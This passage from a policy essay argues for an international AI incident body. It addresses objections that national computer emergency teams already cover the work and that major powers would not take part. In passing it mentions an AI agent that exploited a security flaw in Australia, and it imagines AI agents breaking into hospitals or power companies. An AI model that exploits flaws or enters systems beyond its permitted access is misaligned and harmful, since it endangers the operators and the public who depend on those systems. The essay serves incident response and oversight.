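Governments' computer emergency teams already do part of this work for intrusions, and a new body that duplicated them would waste scarce experts. In many countries the team should be the national contact point.

But many AI incidents are not intrusions. Of the ten cases on which Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria, only the espionage campaign and the exposed Moltbook database were mainly computer security problems. An emergency team has no particular expertise in deepfakes, psychological harm or chatbots that help somebody make a weapon. Even in an intrusion, the team may repair the flaw without investigating why an agent exploited it, which is roughly what happened at first in Australia. Most teams also have no right to see a foreign developer's transcripts. An AI body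 would add that access and staff who know what to look for in them.

### Whether major powers would take part

The other objection is that the United States and China would ignore the body whenever it mattered. They sometimes would, and the American departure from WHO shows that a major power can leave even a long-established organisation.

But major powers cooperate on accidents when they expect to need the same help themselves. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the nuclear notification convention. American hospitals and power companies are large targets, and the US government would want a quick answer if a Chinese AI agent got into one of them. China would want the same if an American agent got into one of its hospitals or power companies.

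The body should also be useful without them. If the US government refused to answer a question about an American AI agent, the staff could still warn other members, compare their logs and ask the developer directly. The EU could demand a report from any developer that sells in its market. EU regulators would need permission to share what they learned, so the founders should arrange that permission before the first emergency.
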